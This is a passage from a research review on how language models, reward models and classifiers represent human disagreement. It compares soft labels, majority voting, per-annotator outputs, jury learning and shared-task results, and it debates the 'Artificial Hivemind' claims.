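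On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, but always forecasting an even split would do about as well there. That forecast would miss by about 45 points where nearly everyone agrees, so the overall result is more impressive. It may be somewhat optimistic, since the profiles came from the same collection of comments the researchers used to test them. Even so, it suggests that these models can produce a wider range of verdicts than they normally do.

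### Newer models are more decisive

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) found that newer models give more consistent answers to difficult dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 tuned models 302 dilemmas in which one action follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, with varied wording and order of options.

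Older models such as Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) often divided their answers between the two actions. Newer and larger models, such as Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and GPT-5.1, usually gave the same answer almost every time. Nineteen of the 22 models leaned towards following the rule. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were the most decisive, and Sauter and Schirmer think preference training is a likely reason, since it may penalise noncommittal answers.

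The evidence is stronger for newer models than for larger ones, because the four Qwen models all had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Llama 2 may also look more undecided than it was. The researchers recorded an even split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a version of a question, and Llama 2 refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the other models.

Decisive models could still change their answers. Mentioning the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering or making the victims members of the user's family typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models with a firm initial preference shifted about as much as the rest. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, about 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to the benefits. Twenty dilemmas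 are too few to show how often the models were decisive where people were divided.

Recent models also leave out some opinions altogether. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), all nine models it tested omitted answers that people give on the European Social Survey.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can agree with most people and still give different reasons. In a study by Machidon and colleagues, the three leading models matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of moral questions. In one example, someone at a toll booth asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash?" The driver says no, because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong.

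The same difference appeared across the questions about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also appealed to promise-keeping more than to any other principle in these cases, and the models used it much less.

A model whose objections are mainly about harm or disrespect might raise none to a broken promise that hurts nobody, although Machidon and colleagues didn't test such cases. The human reasons in their study are also a narrow sample of opinion, because they come from only five people with a broadly Central European background, three for each question.

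### Should an adviser mirror public opinion?

One could reply that none of this is a fault, because a good adviser's views don't have to be distributed like the public's. If 60% of people think an action is acceptable, a model that matched them by varying its verdict would approve of it for 60% of users and condemn it for the rest, so people with the same problem would get opposite advice by chance. The majority can also be wrong. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a dataset for training models on the values of different countries, acknowledges that "culturally representative behavior may conflict with what is normatively desirable". Machidon and colleagues likewise don't expect models to reproduce every human reason.

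This is a good defence of consistent verdicts, but not of poor forecasts. A platform that asks a model how many readers would object to a comment needs an accurate estimate, not the model's own opinion. The defence also doesn't justify the loss that Dierking and colleagues found, where models could no longer tell which answer expressed an opposing view. A model that can't recognise the other side's position will have trouble explaining it to a user or helping them prepare for an argument.

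Consistency can also mislead people who don't know that a question is contested. Russo and colleagues argue that people probably most want advice on dilemmas that divide others, where seeing several points of view is especially useful. They suggest that a model could present the main views in one response. It could do this every time and still indicate the view it rates most convincing, so its answers could be consistent and still cover a range of views.

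Sauter and Schirmer describe three policies for moral dilemmas: decline to answer, apply rules consistently, or weigh the circumstances as people do. They note that weighing the circumstances requires someone to decide whose sensitivities a model should have. Applying rules raises a similar problem, since people also disagree about which rules to use.

### Training that preserves the range

Developers may be able to keep the benefits of post-training while losing less of the range of opinion. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear in answers to a certain kind of question. Training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. In theory, this changes how often the model expresses each view but leaves the mix of answers within each view the same as under ordinary RLHF. If RLHF would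 produce 88% supportive answers and the developer wants 55%, the model can still learn to write the best supportive and opposing answers. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one dimension while moving the balance of views on another closer to its target. The developer still has to choose the target, a kind of decision that social choice theory studies.

Another approach is to train on records of how people answered. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur did better on questions where people were more divided, while the ordinary tuned version did worse. Minitaur, a model of the same kind with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.5, compared with 4.1 for the base model of that size and −0.2 for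 the tuned one.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, further trained a tuned model with 1 billion parameters on the percentages from American opinion surveys. Its average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Adjusting all the original model's probabilities by a single factor, without retraining, reduced the distance to 0.17. About half the improvement may therefore come from correcting the model's overconfidence rather than from learning what people think about particular issues. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost some of its creative ability.

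SimBench's 45 models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) suggests that the problem persists in newer ones. The paper describes Chiron, a model trained on human behaviour and tested on 15 social science studies kept out of its training. Chiron's average error in predicting the spread of people's answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models. The three leading general-purpose models exaggerated or distorted the effects of the experiments more than the smaller open model from which Chiron was built. In one study, the leading models' simulated participants all gave the same answer within each experimental condition.

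Training a separate model on each group's preferences doesn't necessarily preserve the differences between groups. *PLURAL* used DPO to train models on the preferences of particular countries. Each model moved closer to its own country's values, but the models differed from one another less than the countries did.

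## Does training on soft labels do what scale does not?

In tests by Ni and colleagues, small classifiers trained on soft labels forecast disagreement better than far larger language models did. Most classifiers train on the majority label instead, and the choice of label changes what a model learns, regardless of its size.

### What each kind of label teaches

A classifier gives a comment a score s and converts that score into a probability that the comment is toxic, q = 1/(1 + e^−s). The cross-entropy loss has the same form here as in a reward model, so its slope with respect to the score is q − t, where t is the training label. Training therefore raises the score when q is below t and lowers it when q is above t.

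For the six-to-four comment, the majority label is t = 1. The slope is then q − 1, which is negative for every q below 1, so training pushes the forecast past 0.6 towards 1. With the soft label, t = 0.6 and the slope is zero when q is 0.6, so training pushes a forecast of 0.9 down towards 0.6.

Developers can get the same effect without calculating shares by keeping all ten labels as separate training examples. Six of them then have a slope of q − 1 and four have a slope of q, which averages to q − 0.6. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this also holds when the developer picks one annotator's label at random each time the model sees an item. The random choice makes each step noisier but doesn't change the average direction. Training on individual yes-or-no labels therefore keeps the information about disagreement that a majority vote discards.

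A developer who pays for more annotators and then trains on their majority label gets forecasts further from the real split in opinion. On new comments, a model trained this way can at best predict how often a panel's majority will say "toxic". If 60% of people object to a certain kind of comment, the majority will call it toxic 65% of the time with panels of three, 75% with panels of eleven and 98% with panels of 101.

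### Tests on photographs

The best data for comparing these targets comes from image recognition. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 tiny, blurry photographs, about 51 per photograph. Participants chose one of ten categories, such as cat, dog or truck. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained the same network on these judgments in different ways and tested it on photographs it hadn't seen.

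| Training target | Loss against the human distribution (lower is better) | Accuracy | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One random annotator's label, redrawn on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Soft labels and random individual labels gave almost identical results, as the proof implies. Both did much better than majority labels at matching the human distribution, while accuracy hardly changed.

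Equal average slopes can still lead to different results if the network can memorise its examples. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each randomly drawn label fixed for 50 passes through the data, the loss was 0.669, compared with 0.503 when they redrew the labels on every pass. A dataset with only one label per item may therefore make a network more certain than the labels justify, unless the developer stops training early or limits memorisation in some other way.

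Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on soft labels and on the photographs' official categories, and compared the results. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on much less similar ones. Soft labels also reduced the loss against the official category by 29% and 38% respectively, mostly because the networks were less confident when they were wrong.

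These gains are on a task with a ground truth, because each photograph shows either a cat or a dog. People's mistakes are informative here because they show which animals look alike.

### Soft labels as a second task

A developer who still needs a single answer can train a network to give two outputs. In *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021), one output predicts the accepted label and the other predicts the distribution of annotators' labels. The two outputs share most of the network's layers, and training minimises the sum of their losses. Learning to predict the distribution should make the shared layers less prone to overconfidence on ambiguous items.

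Fornaciari and colleagues tried this on two language tasks, labelling parts of speech and judging whether a given stem belongs to a word. The second output raised accuracy from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% on the first task and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% on the second, but F1 on the stem task fell with two of the three loss functions they tried. The experiment shows that annotator disagreement can help a model find the accepted answer. It doesn't show whether the model learned to predict disagreement, because they didn't measure how well the second output matched the annotators.

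Wu, Li and colleagues (*Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, 2023) also studied tasks with a correct answer. They built soft labels from annotators' stated confidence and second choices as well as their disagreements, and found that classifiers trained on these labels were more accurate and better calibrated. This method gets more information from each annotator with little extra work, but a person can be fully confident in a toxicity rating that half the population would reject.

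### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many people objected but not who they were. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of who gave each label by giving a network a separate output for each annotator. All the outputs share the layers that process the text. The training loss for each post is the sum of the losses for the annotators who labelled it. For a new post, the network predicts every annotator's label, and the developer can count these predictions as votes or use their spread to estimate disagreement.

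They tested the method on 27,665 Gab posts, labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, about three per post.

| Model | F1 against the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate network for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared network with one output per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The shared network did best, even at predicting the majority label. One likely reason is that majority labels vary with the panel. Two posts with the same insult may get opposite labels because different people read them, even though each person may label consistently. Separate networks can't learn each person's pattern well because some annotators labelled too few posts.

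The same problem appeared with GoEmotions, which has 82 annotators. The shared network scored higher than the one trained on majority labels on only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped the annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, the shared network scored higher on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

The spread of the predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than the confidence of the model trained on majority votes did. But the 18 outputs may not be necessary, since a model trained to predict only the amount of disagreement on each Gab post did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47.

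Modelling groups of like-minded annotators is a compromise between one output for everyone and one for each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree with each other and trains on each cluster's labels. Its models outperformed both majority voting and individual annotator models, and used fewer resources than the individual models. Clusters also help with annotators who have labelled very little, since the model can learn from others who tend to agree with them.

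### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual people's labels, a platform can choose whose predictions to count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a toxicity classifier that works this way:

1. Train a model to predict how each person in the dataset would rate any comment, much as a film service predicts how a subscriber would rate a film.
2. Have the platform set the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men.
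3. Draw jurors at random from the dataset to fill those seats, and predict each one's rating of the comment.
4. Repeat the draw many times and take the median of the juries' average ratings.

Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another would call a comment toxic. A twelve-person jury with six seats for each group has an expected toxic share of 60%. If the first group gets only two seats, the expected share falls to 47%, and the verdict will usually go the other way. An ordinary dataset's annotators are also a mix of groups, but the mix depends on who happened to sign up for the work.

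Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found in the juries implied by a large toxicity dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gave everyone the same prediction.

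A jury can only draw on people in the dataset, though. If few non-binary people rated comments, giving them many more seats means relying more heavily on those few.

### Predicting from people's traits

A model that identifies annotators only by an ID number can't predict the ratings of someone new. Parappan and Henao (2025), in *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, used traits such as age, gender, race, education and location instead. For each text, a language model describes two values that might lead someone to call the text safe and two that might lead someone to call it unsafe. A small network combines these descriptions with a person's traits and estimates the probability that someone like them would say "unsafe". Averaging these probabilities across everyone gives a forecast for the population.

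The test data had far more ratings per item than most datasets. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual shares of people who objected.

| Model | DICES, 990 conversations (66 ratings each) | DICES, 350 conversations (104 ratings each) | D3, social media comments (30 ratings each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One output per annotator | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
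| Text and traits | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Described values and traits | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Using one output per annotator improved only slightly on text alone. In most cases, adding traits to the text also helped only slightly. The larger gain in the last row could come from the described values, the traits or the training method, which also rewarded matching the overall split on each item.

Parappan and Henao held out texts rather than annotators for testing, so the network had already trained on ratings from most or all of the annotators whose ratings it had to predict. The traits may have helped partly by identifying individual annotators, as in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues, especially in the smaller DICES set, which has about 100 raters and nine recorded traits.

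### The LeWiDi competition

LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements, is a competition that compares many of these methods on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its third edition, which used four datasets:

- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 replies in imagined conversations, each rated from 1 to 6 by four to six people.
- **Irony:** 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages, each labelled ironic or not by about five people.
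- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 by the same four people according to how closely they match in meaning.
- **Inference:** 500 items from VariErr NLI, labelled by another fixed group of four.

Teams could enter two tasks. In Task A, a system predicts the distribution of answers to each item, and in Task B, it predicts each named annotator's answer. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table shows the Task A errors of the top four.

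| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (fine-tuned large language model) | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa (prompted large language model) | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter (small fine-tuned model) | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| McMaster (small fine-tuned model) | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 |
| Same forecast for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

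For sarcasm and paraphrase, the error is the average number of steps each vote would have to move along the rating scale to match the forecast. For irony, it is twice the total variation distance, so the winner missed the share of people who saw irony by 21 percentage points on average. A forecast that was the same every time missed it by 26 points.

The Task B errors below are the percentage of wrong labels for irony and inference. For sarcasm and paraphrase, they are the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the rating scale's length.

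| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 15.6% | 28.9% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| DeMeVa | 17.2% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| twinhter | 22.8% | 31.9% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| McMaster | 21.3% | 31.1% | 19.9% | 34.3% |
| Most common answer every time | 23.9% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 34.5% |

On irony, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than giving the most common answer every time, and its advantage was under three percentage points. The dataset had 506 annotators but only about five per exchange, so it often contained little information about any one person.

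Large language models took the top two places overall, but size doesn't explain the ranking well. The winning team trained its model on the competition data and showed it each annotator's past answers. In the team's tests, past answers brought large gains, while demographic details made almost no difference. Twinhter, a small fine-tuned model, won on paraphrase and tied for first on predicting the distribution for inference. A small model from PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL on predicting the distribution for irony. The entry by Ruiz and colleagues that drew ten samples from a reasoning model came fifth on Task A.

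The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested prompting without further training. It gave language models ten of an annotator's past answers, asked how that person would label a new item, and pooled the predictions into a distribution. The models picked up personal habits. One annotator in the paraphrase data gave a score of 0 far more often than the others, and the models did the same when imitating that person.

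But the results depended heavily on the model. On sarcasm, GPT-4o had an error of 0.792, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had 1.157, almost as high as the error from giving the same forecast every time. McMaster's fine-tuned model scored 0.803 with a tiny fraction of Llama's parameters. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones might need less help.

Ignatev and colleagues also noticed that their models often predicted unanimous answers where people had disagreed. Pooling each person's most likely label could produce this error. If every annotator has a 60% chance of calling a reply ironic, "ironic" is the best guess for each of them, so the pooled forecast is 100% ironic. Averaging the probabilities would give 60%.

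Task A and Task B can therefore call for different training. In the 2023 competition, which did cover hate speech and offensiveness, *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) predicted each annotator separately but stopped training when the pooled prediction was at its best. Its method loses some accuracy on the distribution but provides predictions about individuals. In 2025, though, the top three systems all built their distributions from predictions about individuals, so the loss of accuracy needn't be large.

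Every annotator in the 2025 test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how the systems would perform on a real platform. The three leading systems also used annotators' written explanations for their paraphrase and inference labels, and a platform will rarely have such explanations. None of the four datasets contains judgments of whether something is toxic, fair or morally acceptable.

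### Training language models to state the split

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give a label, a reason and a confidence score that matches the share of annotators who agree with the label. In the first stage, the models imitate worked examples. Items on which annotators agreed count for more when the model learns to choose a label, so a unanimous comment has three times the weight of one that split annotators six to four. Divided items count for more when the model learns to explain why people might differ.

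The second stage uses reinforcement learning. Part of the reward is for the quality of the reasons, and part is one minus the gap between the stated confidence and the share of people who chose that label. For the six-to-four comment, "toxic, 60%" gets the full 1 for confidence and "toxic, 90%" gets 0.7. A reward for matching the majority label would be the same for both answers.

The table shows the average gap between the forecast and the actual share for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters.

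| Training | Sarcasm | Positive or negative emotion | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Majority labels | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Majority labels, then reinforcement learning on them | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Labels, reasons and human agreement | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full two-stage method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

Rewarding the model for choosing the majority label did not improve its forecasts. More than four-fifths of the full method's improvement over training on majority labels came from adding reasons and human agreement to the ordinary training examples, so a developer could get most of the benefit without the more elaborate steps. The full method didn't reduce accuracy, which was 83.6% on offensiveness, compared with 81.7% for training on majority labels.

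Judging by the average agreement in each dataset, a model that always answered 50% would miss by roughly 0.26, 0.25 and 0.33. The untrained model did much worse than that on sarcasm, and the fully trained model did clearly better on all three. Training on one task only partly carried over to others. After training on sarcasm, the model's gap on offensiveness was 0.228, about midway between its gap with no training and its gap after training on offensiveness.

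Lu and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters, so their study can't show whether a much larger model would need this training. The datasets also have only three to six annotators per item, which makes the soft labels imprecise.

### More annotators or more comments?

If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, the share who call it toxic in a random panel of n people has a standard error of √(0.24/n). Reducing that error to five percentage points for a single comment takes about a hundred annotators.

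Training is different, because a model can learn from many similar comments at once. Suppose a developer can afford B labels for comments containing a certain insult, with n labels on each. The model has to learn what share of people object to such comments on average. If the labels within a comment have variance w, and the true share varies between comments with variance b, the variance of the estimate is

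(w + nb)/B

This is smallest when n is 1. The table assumes a budget of 3,000 labels and a true share that averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between comments (so b is 0.04 and w is 0.20).

| Labels per comment | Number of comments | Standard error for one comment at 60% | Standard error for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.49 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
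| 100 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.037 |

So it makes sense to spread training labels over many comments and concentrate test labels on a few. But besides the risk of memorisation, single labels have the serious weakness that they don't show whether people disagree about a comment. If everyone finds 60% of the comments toxic and nobody finds the other 40% toxic, about 60% of single labels will be "toxic", just as if people split six to four on every comment. With two labels per comment, the pairs would match 100% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second. A developer who wants to find contested comments therefore needs at least some repeated labels.

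The experimental evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used the same photographs throughout and varied the number of votes on each. Cycling through the individual votes gave a loss of 0.565 with five votes per photograph and 0.524 with fifty, a modest improvement for ten times as many labels. Five individual votes also did better than a single majority label from about fifty votes, which gave a loss of 0.728. Soft labels did slightly worse than individual votes at every number of votes tested, although with only five runs per setting this could be chance.

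In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) give more importance to having many annotators per item. They trained a model on about 42,000 posts labelled for hate speech, most by three to five annotators. Soft labels made the model's forecasts only slightly better than majority labels did, and the model was still too confident about posts that divided people. The method worked much better on ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. They cite Gruber and colleagues, who compared adding labels with adding items, as further evidence for collecting many labels per item.

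The small gain on hate speech may also come from how Khurana and colleagues calculated the soft labels. They applied a softmax to the vote counts, which turns a 3–2 vote into 73% instead of 60%, and would turn a 6–4 vote, also 60%, into 88%. Hate speech and inference are also different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels. A direct test would fix the total number of labels on one set of toxic comments and vary only how many each comment gets.

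### What soft labels leave unsettled

Soft labels preserve mistakes along with opinions. If one annotator in ten answers at random, a comment that everyone else finds harmless will get a soft label of about 5% toxic. Majority voting would ignore that 5%, so removing careless annotators matters at least as much with soft labels.

Soft labels also describe only the people who did the labelling. If a platform's annotators are mostly young Americans, a perfect soft-label model will predict the opinions of young Americans.

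A forecast of 60% doesn't determine whether to remove the comment. One popular approach is for the model to refer divided cases to a person. Suppose a wrong decision is four times as bad as having a person review the comment. The platform should then refer any comment whose forecast lies between 25% and 75%, because either automatic decision would go against more than a quarter of people. A model trained on majority labels could easily give the six-to-four comment a forecast of 95% and so fail to refer it.

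Khurana and colleagues built a more elaborate version, which estimates the crowd's distribution separately and abstains when the main model's prediction is far from it. On inference, they measured how many items each method could answer while matching the majority label 90% of the time. Abstaining when the model's confidence was low let it answer 8% of the items, while abstaining when its prediction was far from the estimated crowd distribution let it answer 36%. On hate speech, the two methods were almost tied, at 69% and 70%. Soft labels didn't help there either. At a required accuracy of 95%, a model trained on them could answer 32% of posts, compared with 48% for one trained on majority labels.

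Khurana and colleagues point out that abstaining assumes someone else can decide better. A moderator may know the slang or have access to the rest of the conversation, which helps if the model was missing context. But if six in ten people would still remove the comment after seeing all the context, a moderator drawn from the same population has a 60% chance of removing it, and the outcome depends on which moderator is on shift.

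Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for some of these cases. In their data, when the model predicted "not hateful" but also predicted that annotators would disagree, the real majority was more likely to have called the post hateful. A platform could therefore treat such posts as hateful by default. This would catch more of the posts that most annotators object to but also remove more that most of them accept, so the platform would still have to decide how many wrongful removals to tolerate for each hateful post it catches.

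## What pooled judgments do to the values a model learns

Majority voting removes minority views from training data, and hiring more annotators removes them more completely. Suppose 60% of a population would call a certain kind of comment toxic. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators will do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic and 40% would call it harmless. If 101 randomly chosen annotators judge it, the chance that most of them will call it toxic is 98%. If a developer labels 1,000 such comments with one annotator each, about 400 will get the label "harmless". With a majority vote of five annotators, about 317 will, and with a majority vote of 101, only about 20 will. The labels in the last dataset are therefore nearly unanimous, even though two in five people would call each comment harmless.

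Voting also magnifies mistakes in recruitment. Suppose 60% of the population holds a view but only 45% of the people a developer hires do. A single annotator will express it 45% of the time, a majority vote among five annotators will favor it 41% of the time, and a vote among 101 only 16% of the time.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". That is true where members of a group tend to vote alike and are outnumbered. But Davani and colleagues found that most disagreement about offensive comments was between people from the same region. Majority voting always discards the losing opinion, but the people who held it may have little else in common, and many will be in the majority on the next comment.

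### Hate speech with three votes per post

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for this effect in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half. In 43% of the divided test posts, all three annotators agreed that the post was harmful but disagreed on whether it was hate speech or offensive.

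They trained the same small language model in three ways.

| Training | Matched the majority, unanimous posts | Matched the majority, divided posts | Matched a minority annotator, divided posts | Average confidence in wrong answers between "hateful" and "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% | 64.8% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% | 49.5% |

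Muhumuza and colleagues treat the drop of more than 20 points on divided posts as a failure that none of the methods fixed. But a small panel's majority answer often differs from the most common answer in the population. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and the rest offensive, even a model that always said "hateful" would match the majority of a three-person panel only 65% of the time. The measure also gives soft labels no credit for preserving the minority view, because a model that learns a two-to-one split perfectly still outputs the majority label.

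The confidence column is better evidence about pooling. The model trained on majority labels had the highest confidence when it was wrong, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss more of these posts. Some of the low confidence in the last row probably comes from averaging the outputs for 106 annotators, which tends to even out the probabilities.

The annotators also marked the words that led them to their labels. In 58% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels for these posts, more than half of the marked words were the same. This suggests that they noticed the same content but disagreed about when offensive content becomes hateful, although there is little else to mark in a short post with one slur.

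### Contested pairs of chatbot responses

Reward models trained on enough data from people who disagree rank responses by Borda count. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether reward models in practice give two responses closer scores when annotators disagree about which is better. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair, and found that preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

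They sorted the causes into ten categories. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Others included formatting, unclear requests, taste in creative writing, and errors that some annotators missed or forgave. Disagreements over safety (16%) and over which of two refusals was better (20%) appeared only in the MultiPref sample. The study is therefore mostly about taste and less about values.

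A reward model trained on pooled HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5, scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed which was better. When annotators disagreed, the gap was 1.22, and when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, it was 1.34. Pairs that most annotators called a tie had a gap of 0.86. The gap was slightly smaller for contested pairs than for clear wins, but the model scored contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

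Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, reward models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's didn't help. It lowered the model's confidence on all pairs, including those on which people agreed.

One reason may be that a response everyone finds average can get the same single score as one that half the readers love and half hate. When the researchers trained models to predict an average and a variance for each response, detection of disagreement rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Predicting the whole distribution of ratings raised it to 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable. The average-and-variance models predicted which response people preferred as well as the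 others did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the same approach to four datasets and compares it with training on majority labels.

Developers also use language models as judges that read two responses and name a winner or declare a tie. The table shows how often a judge named a winner.

| Annotators' opinions | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
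| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred different responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge also tended to favour compliance over refusal. When annotators disagreed over whether a chatbot should have answered a potentially harmful request, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a test that uses a model judge. Of the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured complying in all 21. A developer who trained a chatbot to do well on this test would be teaching it to comply in cases where people disagree about whether it should.

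### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Most preference datasets have only a few votes per item, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per item for *Artificial Hivemind*. People rated 750 responses to open-ended requests on a scale of 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs. The researchers then scored the same responses with 56 language models, six leading reward models and four model judges.

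All three kinds of scorer matched the average human rating less well on responses that divided people and on responses that people rated about equally good. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training has led these systems to score responses as if everyone shared a single idea of quality.

Some of the drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. Suppose each response gets 25 ratings. If the true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 across all responses, and individual ratings of one response have a standard deviation of 1, a scorer that knew every true average would have a correlation of 0.95 with the observed averages. If the true averages of contested responses have a standard deviation of only 0.3, and individual ratings have one of 1.2, the same scorer would have a correlation of 0.78. The most contested group in the study also contained only about 15 responses. The result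 is a useful warning about how well these scores work on contested responses, but how much of the drop comes from pooled training is unknown.

The study is better known for another claim, that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In September 2026 Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed three parts of the evidence for it:

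- **The main example.** Jiang and colleagues wrote that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a new set of responses from 15 models, 81% used the river. Weaving came fourth at 14%, behind a sculptor (18%) and a pickpocket (16%), and a long list of rarer images followed. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%.
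- **The baseline.** The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. The critics compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original threshold for high similarity.
- **The remedy.** The original study concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because one method of drawing more varied samples had barely helped. The critics reply that this method has never been shown to increase variety, and that rewording the request does increase it on their measures.

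The critics accept that the answers are concentrated. Even by their stricter baseline, pairs of answers in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But they say the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, partly because nobody has collected human answers for comparison. None of their three objections concerns the human ratings or how well reward models and judges match them.

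### Majority labels and prior beliefs

Pooled labels can also reach a model through its prompt. Users often show a model some labelled examples and ask it to label a new one the same way. Earlier studies found that on emotion and morality tasks, models largely ignore the examples and rely on their priors. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested whether majority labels cause this. If different annotators make up the majority on different examples, the labels may follow no consistent rule, and a model might treat them as noise.

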